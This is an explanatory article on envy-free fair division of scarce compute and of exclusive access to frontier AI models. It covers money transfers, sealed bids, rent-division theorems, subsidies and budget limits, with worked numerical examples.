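# Envy-free division of scarce compute and frontier AI models

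## What is being divided, and what counts as a fair share?

Fair division is the branch of economics and mathematics that studies how to split something among people who each have a claim to it and value it differently. The usual examples are an inheritance, a divorce settlement and the rooms of a shared flat. Frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, are a newer case. They are expensive to build and few organisations have one, but many people, firms and governments want a share of what they produce. A claimant is any person, firm or state with a recognised claim to part of such an asset.

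### Four things that "sharing a model" can mean

Sharing a frontier model can mean sharing any of four assets, which behave very differently when divided.

The model itself is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with training, and one holder's copy takes nothing away from another's. Companies often choose to keep the weights of their best models secret, for commercial or safety reasons, but the weights are not inherently scarce. If weights were all that mattered, there would be no division problem, because everyone could have a copy.

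Running the model, however, takes compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and a chip busy with one user's request can't serve another's at the same time. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in August 2025 that the company had better models than its new GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them. Compute is limited, but it can be divided by the chip and by the hour. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes how a research institute splits one pool of chips among its own projects with time budgets and time-slicing.

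A claimant has exclusive use of a model when nobody else can use it, and early use when others can't use it for some months. Each is an indivisible asset, meaning it must go whole to one claimant, because splitting it would destroy it. *Fair Division with Subsidy*, by Halpern and Shah, gives the textbook example of a single ring that two people want. Whoever goes without the ring will envy the other unless money changes hands.

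The last item to divide is the profits. They are money, so they can be divided to the cent, and everyone prefers more to less. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson, 2007) recommends equal division when there is only one good and everyone wants more of it, leaving aside differences in effort or talent. Company shares are almost as easy to divide as cash, but they may carry votes, and control of a company looks much more like exclusive use than like money.

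Dividing one of these assets can change the value of the others. Handing out the weights would end exclusive use and probably reduce profits. A claimant with a data centre would also get far more from the same weights than a claimant without one.

### "Unique" and "unpriced"

An asset is unique here when a claimant who goes without it cannot buy a substitute. It is unpriced when no market shows what it is worth. Neither word fits all four assets. A subscription to a public chatbot has a price and many competitors. Rented compute also has a price, though measures of it differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an hour on Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, cost $2.74 based on actual transactions and $3.53 based on advertised rates.

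Exclusive use of the strongest AI model is the clearest example of a resource that is both unique and hard to value. Nobody regularly sells six months of such access, so there is no record of past sales, and a drug company, an army and an education ministry would presumably value it very differently. The access also becomes less unusual as competitors catch up, so it is worth most early on, when people know least about its value.

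A fair division has to start from what a chip-hour is worth to each claimant, even where a market price exists. To one claimant, an hour may be worth ten times what buyers currently pay for it, and to another it may be worth nothing.

Compute was still scarce in late 2026. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chip models by 17% to 21% from October 1. Meanwhile, Nvidia's data center revenue grew 110% from a year earlier, to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. Weekly prices are noisier. The implied rental prices of two of Nvidia's newer chips moved in opposite directions in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

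### Five definitions

A claimant's valuation of an asset is the largest sum they would give up for it, if able to pay. Most of the theory also assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that a claimant's wellbeing equals the value of what they hold, plus any money they receive or minus any money they pay. Someone who values a model at $100 and pays $30 for it is $70 better off. This makes the arithmetic easy, but *Rent division* (Zhao and de Raaij, 2026) lists budget limits among the things the assumption fails to capture.

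A division is efficient if no change would benefit one claimant without harming another. Efficiency tests for waste, not equality, so giving everything to one person is usually efficient.

A division among n equal claimants is proportional if each considers their share worth at least 1/n of the whole. *Achieving Envy-freeness and Equitability with Monetary Transfers* (Aziz, 2021) traces the popularity of this guarantee to the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus, who wrote about it in 1948.

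A division is envy-free if no claimant prefers another's share, payments included, to their own. Write Aᵢ for what claimant i holds, pᵢ for the money i receives (negative if i pays), and vᵢ for i's valuation. Then for every pair of claimants i and j,

vᵢ(Aᵢ) + pᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) + pⱼ

Note that the same vᵢ stands on both sides. Claimant i judges both shares, and j's opinion of either one doesn't enter.

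The economist Duncan Foley usually gets the credit for this test, which he published in 1967. Thomson points out that Jan Tinbergen had already written a few pages on the idea, after conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. Foley had each person "imagine changing places with every other" and called the allocation equitable if nobody wanted to change (quoted in Velez 2016, *Fairness and externalities*). Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, simplified this to the comparison of shares in the inequality above. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin built an ideal of "equality of resources" on the test in 1981, according to an *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian.

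Foley's and Varian's versions differ when claimants care about what the others hold, as they probably do with AI. If a state's rival has sole control of a powerful model, the state compares only its own share with the rival's under Varian's version. Under Foley's, it imagines swapping shares, so that it has the model and the rival doesn't, and most of its gain may come from removing the threat. Velez argues for Foley's version in such cases, provided that each claimant cares only about which shares the others hold, not about who holds which share. That condition looks doubtful for states, which care a great deal whether an ally or an enemy has the model.

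### A proportional division that leaves envy

Suppose a hospital, a university and a weather office have equal claims to one computing cluster, and the day is split into three eight-hour shifts. The table shows how much each claimant values a year's use of each shift, in thousands of dollars. The numbers are invented, and every claimant happens to value the whole cluster at 100.

| | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
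|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| University | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Weather office | 30 | 20 | 50 |

If the hospital gets the mornings, the university the afternoons and the weather office the nights, their shares are worth 40, 60 and 50 by their own valuations. All three receive more than a proportional share, which is one third of 100, or about 33. But the division isn't envy-free, because the hospital values the university's afternoons at 50 and its own mornings at only 40.

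Proportionality can miss envy because it compares each share only with the whole, not with the other shares. With two claimants, a proportional division is also envy-free, because if I hold at least half by my own valuation, you hold at most half. With three, I may hold only a third, and the other two-thirds may be split so unevenly that I prefer someone else's share to mine. Thomson makes the general point that with more than two people, doing at least as well as equal division does not rule out envy.

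The converse holds if the claimants divide the entire asset and each values the whole at the sum of its parts. If the hospital values no share above its own, then its own is worth at least the average of the three, which is a third of the total.

Valuations of compute can violate the second condition. Suppose the hospital has one large job that needs the full cluster around the clock, so a single shift is worth 10 to it and all three together are worth 100. If each party gets one shift, the hospital envies nobody, because it values every shift at 10. But it has only a tenth of the total value instead of a third. Aziz calls such valuations superadditive, meaning that two bundles together are worth at least as much as the sum of their separate values. Organisations that want to train large models are likely to value shares of a cluster this way.

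### No comparison of happiness

To apply the envy test to the table, we compare numbers within each row, such as the hospital's 40 and the hospital's 50. We don't need to compare the hospital's 40 with the university's 60, or decide whether a patient's scan does more good than a student's thesis. Velez lists avoiding such controversial comparisons of wellbeing between people as one of the test's main merits. This matters a lot for AI, because there is no common scale of welfare for a ministry, a start-up and a private citizen.

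Aziz uses a rival criterion, equitability, which does require comparing utilities between claimants. A division is equitable if every claimant ends up with the same utility, so utilities of 40, 60 and 50 would fail even if no one wanted to swap.

Halpern and Shah add the qualification that comparing claimants' valuations starts to make sense once they are stated in money, because they then share a unit. But this makes only dollar amounts comparable. A thousand dollars may be trivial to one claimant and a month's food to another, and quasi-linear utility counts it the same for both.

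### Is the absence of envy enough?

Economists mostly don't use "envy" to mean resentment. In Thomson's usage, a claimant "envies" whenever they would prefer another's share, with no ill feeling involved. Resentment would be a poor measure of justice, because complaints could depend on how spiteful or meek the claimants are rather than on how the shares are divided. Thomson mentions "permutation-proof" as a more neutral name, and Velez prefers "noncontestable".

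Renaming envy-freeness does not solve the problem of levelling down, which is that a division can pass the test even when it leaves everyone worse off. If the cluster is destroyed, all three claimants have nothing, so nobody prefers anyone else's share. The same is true if the owner of a frontier model locks it away from everybody. Cutting each shift into three equal parts and giving every claimant one part of each also prevents envy, because all three shares are identical. But each claimant values that share at about 33, compared with 40, 60 and 50 under the division by whole shifts.

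The standard reply is to require efficiency as well. This rules out the smashed cluster and the equal slices, because in each case there is another division that all three claimants prefer. It may not rule out the locked-away model, since keeping it locked may be efficient if its release would seriously harm some of the claimants. For divisible goods, under standard assumptions about preferences, some division is both efficient and envy-free. In Thomson's proof, every claimant gets the same purchasing power and buys at market prices. Nobody envies anyone else, because each could have afforded any other's purchases, and the division is efficient by the usual argument for market equilibria.

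In the example, that procedure has the university give the hospital a tenth of its afternoon shift, or 48 minutes a day. The hospital now values its own share at 40 + 5 = 45 and the university's remaining afternoons at exactly 45, so it no longer envies the university. The university keeps 54 and the weather office 50. As long as no money changes hands, no further trade can help one of them without hurting another.

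Pairing the test with efficiency answers the crude form of the objection but not a milder one. Efficiency excludes only waste that could be removed without making anyone worse off. It still allows a division that leaves two claimants with far less than they might have had, if the alternative would make a third envious. In the example, the correction lowers the sum of the three valuations only from 150 to 149, but the loss could be larger in other cases.

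Another objection is that the envy test ignores how the asset came to exist. Holcombe's *Absence of envy does not imply fairness* calls the equation of no envy with fairness "fundamentally flawed" because it judges the outcome. The test suits goods that belong to everyone in common, such as a bequest, but frontier models were built by particular people with particular investors' money. Thomson considers the concept's main limitation to be that when people produce the goods and differ in how productive they are, there may be no division that is both envy-free and efficient. So the envy test can't establish who the claimants are, or whether the builders' claim counts for more than anyone else's, and somebody has to settle those questions on other grounds before applying it.

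A division can be free of both envy and waste and still look wrong. Zhao and de Raaij give the example of three flatmates who share a total rent of 3. Each wants a different room, which they value at 3, and values the other two at nothing. Suppose each gets the room they want, but the first flatmate pays the entire rent. The first flatmate then gains nothing overall, while the other two live free and are each 3 better off. Nothing is wasted, and the first flatmate doesn't envy the others, because a free room they have no use for would also leave them with a gain of zero. Zhao and de Raaij conclude that envy-freeness needs a further rule for choosing among the divisions that satisfy it. One rule they suggest is to pick the division in which the worst-off person does best, which here would split the rent equally.

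## Can one indivisible asset be shared without envy if money changes hands?

Yes, provided that the right claimant gets the asset and can afford to compensate the others. Halpern and Shah suppose that Alice values a ring at $100, Bob values it at $150, and a third party is willing to hand out money. To avoid envy, the ring has to go to Bob. If Alice gets it, Bob needs at least $150 to stop envying her, but Alice would rather have that money than the ring, so she envies Bob. If Bob gets the ring, Alice needs at least $100, and Bob won't envy her as long as she gets no more than $150.

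Bob can also pay Alice with his own money. If he pays her $t, he is left with $(150 − t) and she has $t. He envies her if t is above 75, and she envies him if t is below 50, so any payment from $50 to $75 leaves neither envying the other.

### The range for the payment

Suppose n claimants have equal claims to one asset, and let v₁ be the highest valuation and v₂ the second highest. Assume budget balance, meaning that the payments among the claimants sum to zero.

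Everyone who goes without the asset holds only money. They must all receive the same sum t, or whoever got less would envy whoever got more. The holder therefore pays out (n − 1)t in total. If the holder values the asset at v, they don't envy the others as long as

v − (n − 1)t ≥ t, which means t ≤ v/n

A claimant who goes without, and who values the asset at w, compares t with what they would have in the holder's place. They don't envy the holder as long as

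t ≥ w − (n − 1)t, which means t ≥ w/n

Both conditions can hold only if v is at least as large as every w. So the highest valuer takes the asset, and the division is envy-free exactly when

v₂/n ≤ t ≤ v₁/n

Fujinaka (2008), in *A Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism for fair division*, gives essentially this proof and credits the result to a 1995 paper by Koichi Tadenuma and William Thomson.

Suppose a drug company, an army and an education ministry have equal claims to six months' exclusive use of a frontier model, which they value at $90 million, $60 million and $30 million respectively (invented figures). None of them envies another if the company takes the model and pays each of the others between $20 million and $30 million. If each payment is $20 million, the company pays $40 million in total and is left with $50 million in value. The army has $20 million and would have the same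 in the company's place, since 60 − 40 = 20, so it would envy the company if the payments were any smaller. If each payment is $30 million, all three end up with $30 million, so the company would envy the others if it paid them any more.

These divisions are also proportional. The ministry values a third of the model at 10 and receives at least 20. Its valuation doesn't affect the range for t, so it would collect the same money even if it had no use for the model. The payment compensates the ministry for giving up an equal claim, and the size of that claim doesn't depend on how much it wanted the model.

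The formula also describes a sale in which the three claimants jointly own the model, sell it to one of themselves at a price P, and split the proceeds equally. Each receives t = P/3, and the division is envy-free at any price from 60 to 90. Below 60, the army would also want to buy the model, and above 90, nobody would.

The range of envy-free payments has a width of (v₁ − v₂)/n. If the two highest valuers agree on what the asset is worth, only one payment is envy-free. Claimants have room to dispute the payment only when one of them values the asset well above the rest.

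### Knaster's sealed bids

An older procedure by the Polish mathematician Bronisław Knaster gives a different answer. Each claimant submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder takes the asset. Each claimant's fair share is their own bid divided by the number of claimants. In the example, these shares are 30, 20 and 10.

The company now holds something it values at 90, which is 60 more than its fair share, so it pays 60 into a pool. The army takes out its fair share of 20, and the ministry takes out its 10. The three split the remaining 30 equally. The company has paid a net 50, so it gains 40, while the army gains 30 and the ministry gains 20.

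Everyone gets 10 more than their fair share, so the division is proportional. But it isn't envy-free, because the army and the ministry both get only cash, and the ministry gets less than the army.

Knaster's side has some merit. The army gave up a model it valued at 60 and the ministry gave up one it valued at only 30, so perhaps the army lost more. At t = 20 the army receives exactly a third of its own valuation, while the ministry receives 10 more than a third of its own. But the two had equal claims, and the only reason to pay the army more is that it wanted the model more. That is a weak reason when the claims are equal, and a strong desire is also easy to fake.

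The conflict does not arise with two claimants, because only one of them goes without the asset. In the ring example, Knaster's procedure has Bob pay Alice $62.50, the midpoint of the envy-free range.

The Shapley value, a rule for sharing gains within a group, fails the envy test for the same reason as Knaster's procedure. Each claimant receives the value they add on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the claimants could join. *Efficiency, envy-freeness, and Bayesian incentive compatibility in economies with one indivisible good* (Fujinaka, 2007) sets out the payments for a single object. These payments would leave the company with 55, the army with 25 and the ministry with 10 in the example above.

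| Rule | Company | Army | Ministry | Envy-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 20 | 50 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| t = 25 | 40 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| t = 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| Knaster's sealed bids | 40 | 30 | 20 | No |
| Shapley value | 55 | 25 | 10 | No |

The name "Knaster" can be confusing because Aziz uses "Knaster payments" for a formula that leaves every claimant with the same utility. In this example, that formula gives the envy-free division at t = 30, not the sealed-bid result.

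### Rent division and the existence theorems

Economists usually study this problem as rent division, in which flatmates must assign one room to each person and set room prices that add up to the rent. A single frontier model shared among n people can be treated the same way if we add n − 1 "rooms" that are worth nothing to anyone and set the total rent at zero. The model then has a positive price, (n − 1)t, and each worthless room has a price of −t, so its occupant receives t in cash.

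The formula for t settles the case of one asset. Three older results show that envy-free divisions exist much more generally:

- Svensson (1983), in *Large Indivisibles*, considers as many indivisible items as people, together with a fixed amount of one divisible good, which can be money. Each person gets exactly one item. Svensson proves that fair allocations exist in this economy, and that there are prices corresponding to the efficient ones.
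- Maskin (1987), in *On the Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, adapts the methods that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu had used for market equilibrium, which normally require every good to be divisible. According to Brustle, Dippel and colleagues (2019), in *One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy*, Maskin's result implies that n − 1 dollars are enough to remove envy if there are n items, each person can have at most one, and nobody values any item above a dollar.
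- Alkan, Gale and Demange (1991), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Criteria of Justice*, drop the requirement that there be as many items as people. They show that some division is both efficient and envy-free if the amount of money to be distributed is "sufficiently large".

If nobody may end up with less cash than they started with, a pot of 10 is too small to remove the envy over a model that the claimants value at 90, 60 and 30. The budget-balanced version also requires enough money, because the winner must pay (n − 1)t and may not be able to.

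The existence of an envy-free division depends less on quasi-linear utility than the formula for t does. Arunachaleswaran, Barman and Rathi (2018), in *Fully Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Fair Rent Division*, cite a theorem by Sun and Yang that an envy-free rent division exists whenever each person's utility for a room is bounded and falls continuously as the room's price rises. The paper also gives examples where no envy-free division exists because utilities jump or are unbounded.

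Zhao and de Raaij present a different proof that needs only the "miserly tenant" assumption, under which everyone prefers any free room to any room with a positive price. This assumption is tolerable for flats but unrealistic for AI, because it would mean that a drug company prefers getting nothing for free to getting a frontier model for one dollar.

The guarantees get weaker when claimants can hold several items and their preferences over items and money can take any form. Envy-freeness and efficiency can then be incompatible however much money is available, according to a result by Meertens and colleagues that Halpern and Shah cite.

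### Why the asset goes to the highest valuer

With one asset, the algebra forces it into the hands of whoever values it most. The same holds for any number of items. Take an envy-free division and let σ be any other way of handing out the same shares, so that claimant i would get the share of claimant σ(i). No claimant prefers the other share, so for every i

vᵢ(Aᵢ) + pᵢ ≥ vᵢ(A_σ(i)) + p_σ(i)

When we add these inequalities over all the claimants, the payments cancel because each appears once on the left and once on the right. The total value under the existing division is therefore at least as high as under σ. So if reshuffling the shares could raise the total, at least one claimant must have been envious.

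Halpern and Shah also prove the converse, that if no reshuffle of the claimants' bundles raises the total value, some set of payments removes all envy. They draw an arrow from each claimant to every other and label it with how much more the first values the other's items than their own. If Alice has the ring, the arrow from Bob to Alice is labelled +150 and the arrow from Alice to Bob is labelled −100. This loop sums to +50, and no payments can remove all envy when a loop has a positive sum. If Bob has the ring, the loop sums to −50. When no loop has a positive sum, the smallest subsidy for each claimant is the largest sum along any chain of arrows that starts with them, which is $100 for Alice when Bob has the ring.

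This result has an ethical drawback. When money changes hands, a division is envy-free only if the asset goes to whoever is willing to pay the most for it, whether that is an army or an education ministry.

The total value also depends on which shares are chosen. In the earlier example, a hospital, a university and a weather office share a computing cluster, and each values the whole at 100 (thousand dollars a year). If the hospital gets the entire cluster and pays the other two about 33 each, all three end up with about 33. But if the hospital takes the mornings, the university the afternoons and the weather office the nights, the total is 150, so with suitable payments all three could have 50. Both divisions are envy-free, but keeping the cluster whole wastes a third of the value. This problem doesn't arise for exclusive use of a model, which can't be split.

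### Finding a division by computer

The theory leads to a two-step method. First, find the assignment with the highest total value, a standard matching problem that computers solve quickly even for large groups. Then use a linear program, which finds the best solution to a set of linear inequalities, to calculate payments that remove envy.

The cluster's three shifts can be assigned in six ways, with totals of 150, 120, 100, 100, 80 and 50. The assignment with the highest total is the division by shifts described above, in which the hospital envies the university by 10.

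A payment of 5 from the university to the hospital is enough to remove the hospital's envy. The hospital then has 45, and would also have 45 in the university's place. Without money, the university had to give up part of its shift, which was worth 5 to the hospital but 6 to the university. Cash avoids this loss because in this model it is worth the same to both.

To see why suitable payments always exist, it helps to look at the linear program behind the matching step. Peters (2025), in *COMSOC Lecture 6*, uses its "dual", a companion problem that attaches a number qᵢ to each person and a price p_r to each room r. The constraints of the dual are

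qᵢ + p_r ≥ vᵢᵣ for every person i and room r

with equality when r is the room that person i actually gets. So qᵢ is what person i gains from their own room after paying for it, and the inequality means that no other room would give them more at its price. That is exactly envy-freeness. Adding the same amount to every price changes nobody's preferences, so the prices can then move up or down together until they match the rent.

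### Which payment within the range?

In the example, any t from 20 to 30 passes the envy test, but the choice affects the company's net gain, which falls from 50 at t = 20 to 30 at t = 30.

The equal-welfare rule comes from Tadenuma and Thomson's *The fair allocation of an indivisible good when monetary compensations are possible* (1993). As Fujinaka describes it, the rule sets t at the top of the range, v₁/n, so that everyone ends up with the same utility. The maximin rule, which picks the envy-free division that is best for the worst-off claimant, gives the same result when there is one asset. The claimants without the asset are never better off than the holder, so the maximin rule raises t as far as it can.

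Another rule in Alkan and colleagues' paper is based only on money and maximizes the smallest cash payment to any claimant. Here the smallest payment is the company's, which is negative, so the rule sets t at the bottom of the range. Gal, Mash and colleagues warn in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* that this rule can produce the largest gap between claimants that envy-freeness permits, and with a single asset it always does.

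The case for a low t is that the company's extra value may come from its own laboratories and staff. The army could have got 60 out of the model, and the other 30 exists only because the company is good at using it. The case for a high t is that the model belongs to all three equally, and the company could do nothing with it unless the others let it have the model. This is much the same as the dispute over whether the builders of a model have a stronger claim to it than everyone else, and the envy test settles neither.

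Tadenuma and Thomson (1991), in *No-Envy and Consistency in Economies with Indivisible Goods*, consider a more formal criterion called consistency. Suppose the army leaves with its money, and the company and the ministry divide what remains by the same rule. A consistent rule gives each of them what they already had. The equal-welfare rule does so in this example, because the model is worth 90 to the company and the army has taken 30, which leaves 60 to split into 30 each. A rule of always paying the minimum that prevents envy is not consistent. The ministry received 20 before the army left, but the lowest payment that now keeps it from envying the company is 5.

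Gal and colleagues analysed real cases from Spliddit, a free website for dividing rent and other things. Compared with an arbitrary envy-free solution, the maximin rule narrowed the gap between the best-off and worst-off flatmates by 9% of the total rent on average, and it raised the worst-off flatmate's gain by 4%. When 46 users were shown both solutions to a version of their own case, they rated the maximin one as significantly fairer. The sample is small, though, and governments or drug companies may not judge fairness as flatmates do.

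The main weakness of the maximin rule is that it can leave people close to envy. Peters gives an example with a rent of $1,000 in which maximin prices of $100, $500 and $400 leave all three flatmates $200 ahead. But two of them would be equally happy in the cheapest room, so a tiny error in their valuations would make them envious. Peters describes an alternative, the lexislack rule, which maximizes the margin by which people prefer their own room. It sets the prices at $200, $450 and $350, so everyone prefers their own room by at least $150, but the flatmates' gains are less equal, at $100, $250 and $250. On Spliddit data, the lexislack rule was about 20% more robust to errors than maximin.

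For a single asset, the same idea sets t at 25, the middle of the range. The company's valuation could then turn out to be 15 lower, or the army's 15 higher, before either envied the other. At t = 30 the company has no margin. A margin is probably worth some loss of equality, because so little is known about the value of a new frontier model.

### When the money comes from outside

A subsidy is money from outside the group, used to remove envy. If a sponsor pays and no claimant has to, the cheapest envy-free division gives the holder nothing and every other claimant v₂. The total is

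(n − 1) × v₂

as Wu (2026), in *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation*, notes. In the example this comes to 120, which is more than the model is worth to anyone.

The subsidy is so large because it makes every claimant better off instead of moving money between them. Halpern and Shah show how to convert subsidies into payments between claimants by subtracting the average subsidy from each. Subsidies of 0, 60 and 60 average 40, so subtracting 40 gives −40, 20 and 20, which is the budget-balanced division at t = 20. Outside money therefore doesn't reduce envy any further than the claimants' own payments can, and it is useful mainly when the winner cannot pay.

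The two approaches also diverge as the group grows. With budget balance, t shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of claimants, because they are sharing one asset's value. With a subsidy, each additional claimant costs the sponsor another v₂ or more. If 100 claimants have valuations drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the sponsor pays about 97 on average under Wu's formula, for an asset worth at most 1.

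### Many small items are cheaper than one large one

A stock of compute can often be split into many chips or hours, which changes the required subsidy considerably. Brustle and colleagues assume that valuations are additive, meaning that a set of items is worth the sum of its parts, and that no claimant values any single item above one dollar. They prove that some division is then envy-free with a subsidy of at most one dollar per claimant, and at most n − 1 dollars in total for n claimants, however many items there are. *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores* (Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) extends the guarantee to items that some claimants want and others would pay to avoid.

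Brustle and colleagues' method assigns the items in rounds. In each round, every claimant gets at most one item, and the items are matched to claimants so that the round's total value is as high as possible. The rounds continue until no items are left. This keeps the shares close enough that the envy along any chain of claimants adds up to at most one dollar.

If 10 organisations share 10,000 chips, and no chip is worth more than $30,000 to any of them, a sponsor can remove all envy by paying at most $270,000, which is tiny next to the value of the chips. With a single model, the payment can be large relative to the asset's value. If n organisations each value one item at a dollar, removing envy costs the full n − 1 dollars, so exclusive control is the worst case for a sponsor.

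In practice the subsidy is often smaller still. Halpern and Shah examined 3,535 real Spliddit cases and found that 68% needed no subsidy, and 93% needed no more than the highest value anyone placed on a single item. Wu explains part of this pattern for large groups with independent random valuations. If the items can be split equally, with at least two for each claimant, usually no subsidy is needed. If some claimants have to get one item fewer, the subsidy is roughly the top value of one item for each of them. So 100 claimants sharing 200 chips would probably need no subsidy, while 100 claimants sharing 250 chips would need about 50 times the top value of one chip.

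These figures all assume additive valuations, which suit an organisation running many small jobs but not one training a large model. If we assume only that extra items never make a set worse, the best subsidy bound that held for any number of claimants n was until recently (n² − n − 1)/2, in units of the most that one extra item can add to the value of anyone's share. *Subquadratic Subsidies for Nonnegative or Nonpositive Valuations* (Dupré la Tour and Suzuki, 2026) proves a bound that grows more slowly, in proportion to n^(3/2) × √(log n). However, its constant factor is large, so it only becomes smaller than the earlier bound at around 1,800 claimants.

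The unit in the bound matters more than the formula. Suppose again that the hospital has one job that needs the whole cluster, so it values one shift at 10, two at 20 and all three at 100. The third shift adds 80, so the unit is 80, even though the hospital values a single shift at 10. If every claimant needs the whole cluster, splitting it achieves nothing, so the cluster is one indivisible asset and the range for t applies directly.

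## When does a cash payment leave some people without a fair share?

The range for t assumes that the person who values the asset most can afford to pay the others, and that the others will accept money instead of the asset. Either assumption can be false. Cash can also buy less than people expect when they have to compete with a much richer buyer, and someone who bids low may need the asset badly but have very little money.

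### The holder can't afford the compensation

A claimant's budget is the most they can pay, regardless of what the asset is worth to them. In *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments*, Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2026) describe four claimants who each value a single asset at 3 and can each pay at most 2. Whoever takes the asset is left with at least 3 − 2 = 1 in value after paying, so each of the other three must receive at least 1 to avoid envy. Those payments total at least 3, but the holder can pay only 2, so no envy-free division exists.

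The holder is only 0.25 short of what an envy-free division requires. When everyone values the asset equally, the only envy-free payment is v/n to each of the others, which here is 0.75 each, or 2.25 in total. The holder has 2, so a loan of 0.25 would be enough (ignoring interest), and all four claimants would end up with 0.75. A gift would have to be four times as large. If the holder never pays more than 2, they keep 1, so the other three also need 1 each, and a sponsor has to supply the missing 1.

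For one asset and n claimants, the smallest envy-free payment is v₂/n to each of the n − 1 claimants who go without. The highest valuer therefore needs a budget of at least

(1 − 1/n) × v₂

where v₂ is the second-highest valuation. In the earlier example, a drug company, an army and an education ministry value six months' exclusive use of a model at $90 million, $60 million and $30 million. The company needs $40 million in cash. If it can raise only $35 million, there is no envy-free division at all, because handing the model to the army or the ministry would leave the company envious.

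This requirement gets harder to meet as the number of claimants grows. The holder needs half of v₂ with two claimants, 90% with ten, and 99% with a hundred. If a whole population has equal claims to a model, the holder must pay out almost all that the next-highest valuer would have given for it.

Bredereck and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for any number of goods, provided that each claimant values a set of goods at the sum of its parts. If each of the n claimants can pay (1 − 1/n) times their highest valuation of any single good, there is an envy-free division within everyone's budget. The proof takes the subsidies from the round-by-round method of Brustle and colleagues and subtracts the average from each, so claimants with below-average subsidies pay the difference. Each claimant's subsidy is at most their highest single-good valuation below anyone else's, so it is at most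 (1 − 1/n) times that valuation below the average.

The required budget doesn't grow with the number of goods. In the earlier example of 10 organisations sharing 10,000 chips worth at most $30,000 each, no organisation needs more than $27,000 in cash. Budgets are therefore mostly a problem when dividing large indivisible assets, such as exclusive control of a model.

Below the guaranteed level, it can be hard to find out whether a fair division exists. Bredereck and colleagues show that the question is NP-complete when valuations are whole numbers and every claimant's budget is V − 1, where V is the highest valuation of a single good. No known method therefore answers it quickly in all large cases. This is consistent with the guarantee because the hard cases are those in which the number of claimants, n, exceeds V. In those cases a budget of V − 1 is less than the guaranteed level of (1 −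 1/n)V, as in the example with four claimants and a valuation of 3.

The hard part is choosing who gets which goods. Given an allocation, a linear program can quickly determine whether payments within people's budgets would remove the envy. With only one frontier model to allocate, it is enough to check the budget of whoever values it most.

Tight budgets can also change who should get what. In another example from Bredereck and colleagues, three claimants share three goods, which we can think of as one large computing cluster and two small ones.

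| | Large cluster | Each small cluster | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claimant | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Second claimant | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Third claimant | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The second claimant values everything most but has no money to compensate the others. Suppose instead that the first takes the large cluster and pays 2 to the third, while the second takes both small clusters. Then nobody envies anyone else, but the total value falls from 10 to 8. The group loses a fifth of the possible value because the second claimant has no cash.

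Flatmates run into the same problem. *Fair Rent Division on a Budget* (Procaccia, Velez and Yu, 2018) quotes a user of the Spliddit website who complained in 2016, "I was assigned an option that was too expensive for me". In the paper's example, two people share a rent of $1,000, and both value one room at $800 and the other at $200. The better room has to cost $800 to prevent envy, but neither person can pay more than $600.

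Their algorithm finds an envy-free division within the budgets if there is one, and otherwise reports that none exists. It can also find the envy-free division that minimizes the largest overspend, which always exists and shows the group how much someone would need to borrow. If two people value a room equally but only one can pay for it, that person has to get it. *Fair Rent Division* (Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani, 2025) allows a separate budget for each room, and upper and lower limits on rents. Separate budgets seem realistic for AI too, since a bank might lend a company money for chips but not for six months' use of a model. A price cap can also rule out every envy-free division. If a regulator capped the price of the model at $50 million in the example above, the army would envy the buyer.

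One way to avoid the problem is to redefine envy. Bredereck and colleagues note that in the literature on auctions with budgets, a bidder envies another only if they could have paid the other's price. Suppose that the army now values the model at $100 million but can raise only $20 million. If the company takes the model and pays the army and the ministry $11 million each, the army would prefer the company's place, where it would be $78 million ahead. But it can't raise the $22 million, so under the auction definition it does not envy the company, even though it receives only $11 million, a third of its proportional share. This definition makes sense for a seller who owns the asset outright, but it is a poor fit for claimants with equal rights, because the poorer they are, the fewer complaints it allows them.

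Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, suspects that people are rarely willing but unable to pay, since they can borrow or sell what they own. That is plausible for the drug company, which could borrow against its expected profits, but a charity that would use the model to teach children for free has no such profits to borrow against.

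### No sum is enough

Suppose two countries have equal claims to exclusive use of a model, and each thinks its survival depends on having it. Each would choose the model over any sum of money, no matter how much it had to pay for the model. Only one can have exclusive use, so the other will envy the holder however large its compensation. Giving the model to a third country would leave both envious. So if two or more claimants would accept no sum in place of the asset, no cash payment can remove all envy, even if an outside sponsor has unlimited money.

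With only one such claimant, this obstacle disappears. That claimant takes the asset and compensates the others, if it can afford to.

The result is the same when the compensation demanded is finite but unaffordable, for example if each country would give up the model for $10 trillion but nobody can raise more than $1 trillion.

The theorems that guarantee an envy-free division exclude such cases by assuming that money can always compensate. For any two items, some difference in price must make a claimant indifferent between them. Quasi-linear utility implies this because it gives every asset a finite value, and a payment above that value makup for not getting the asset. Without quasi-linear utility, theorists have to add the assumption separately. *Fair Division with Money and Prices* (2022) summarizes the older results as requiring only that utility increases with money, and omits the requirement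 that enough money can outweigh a preference for one item over another.

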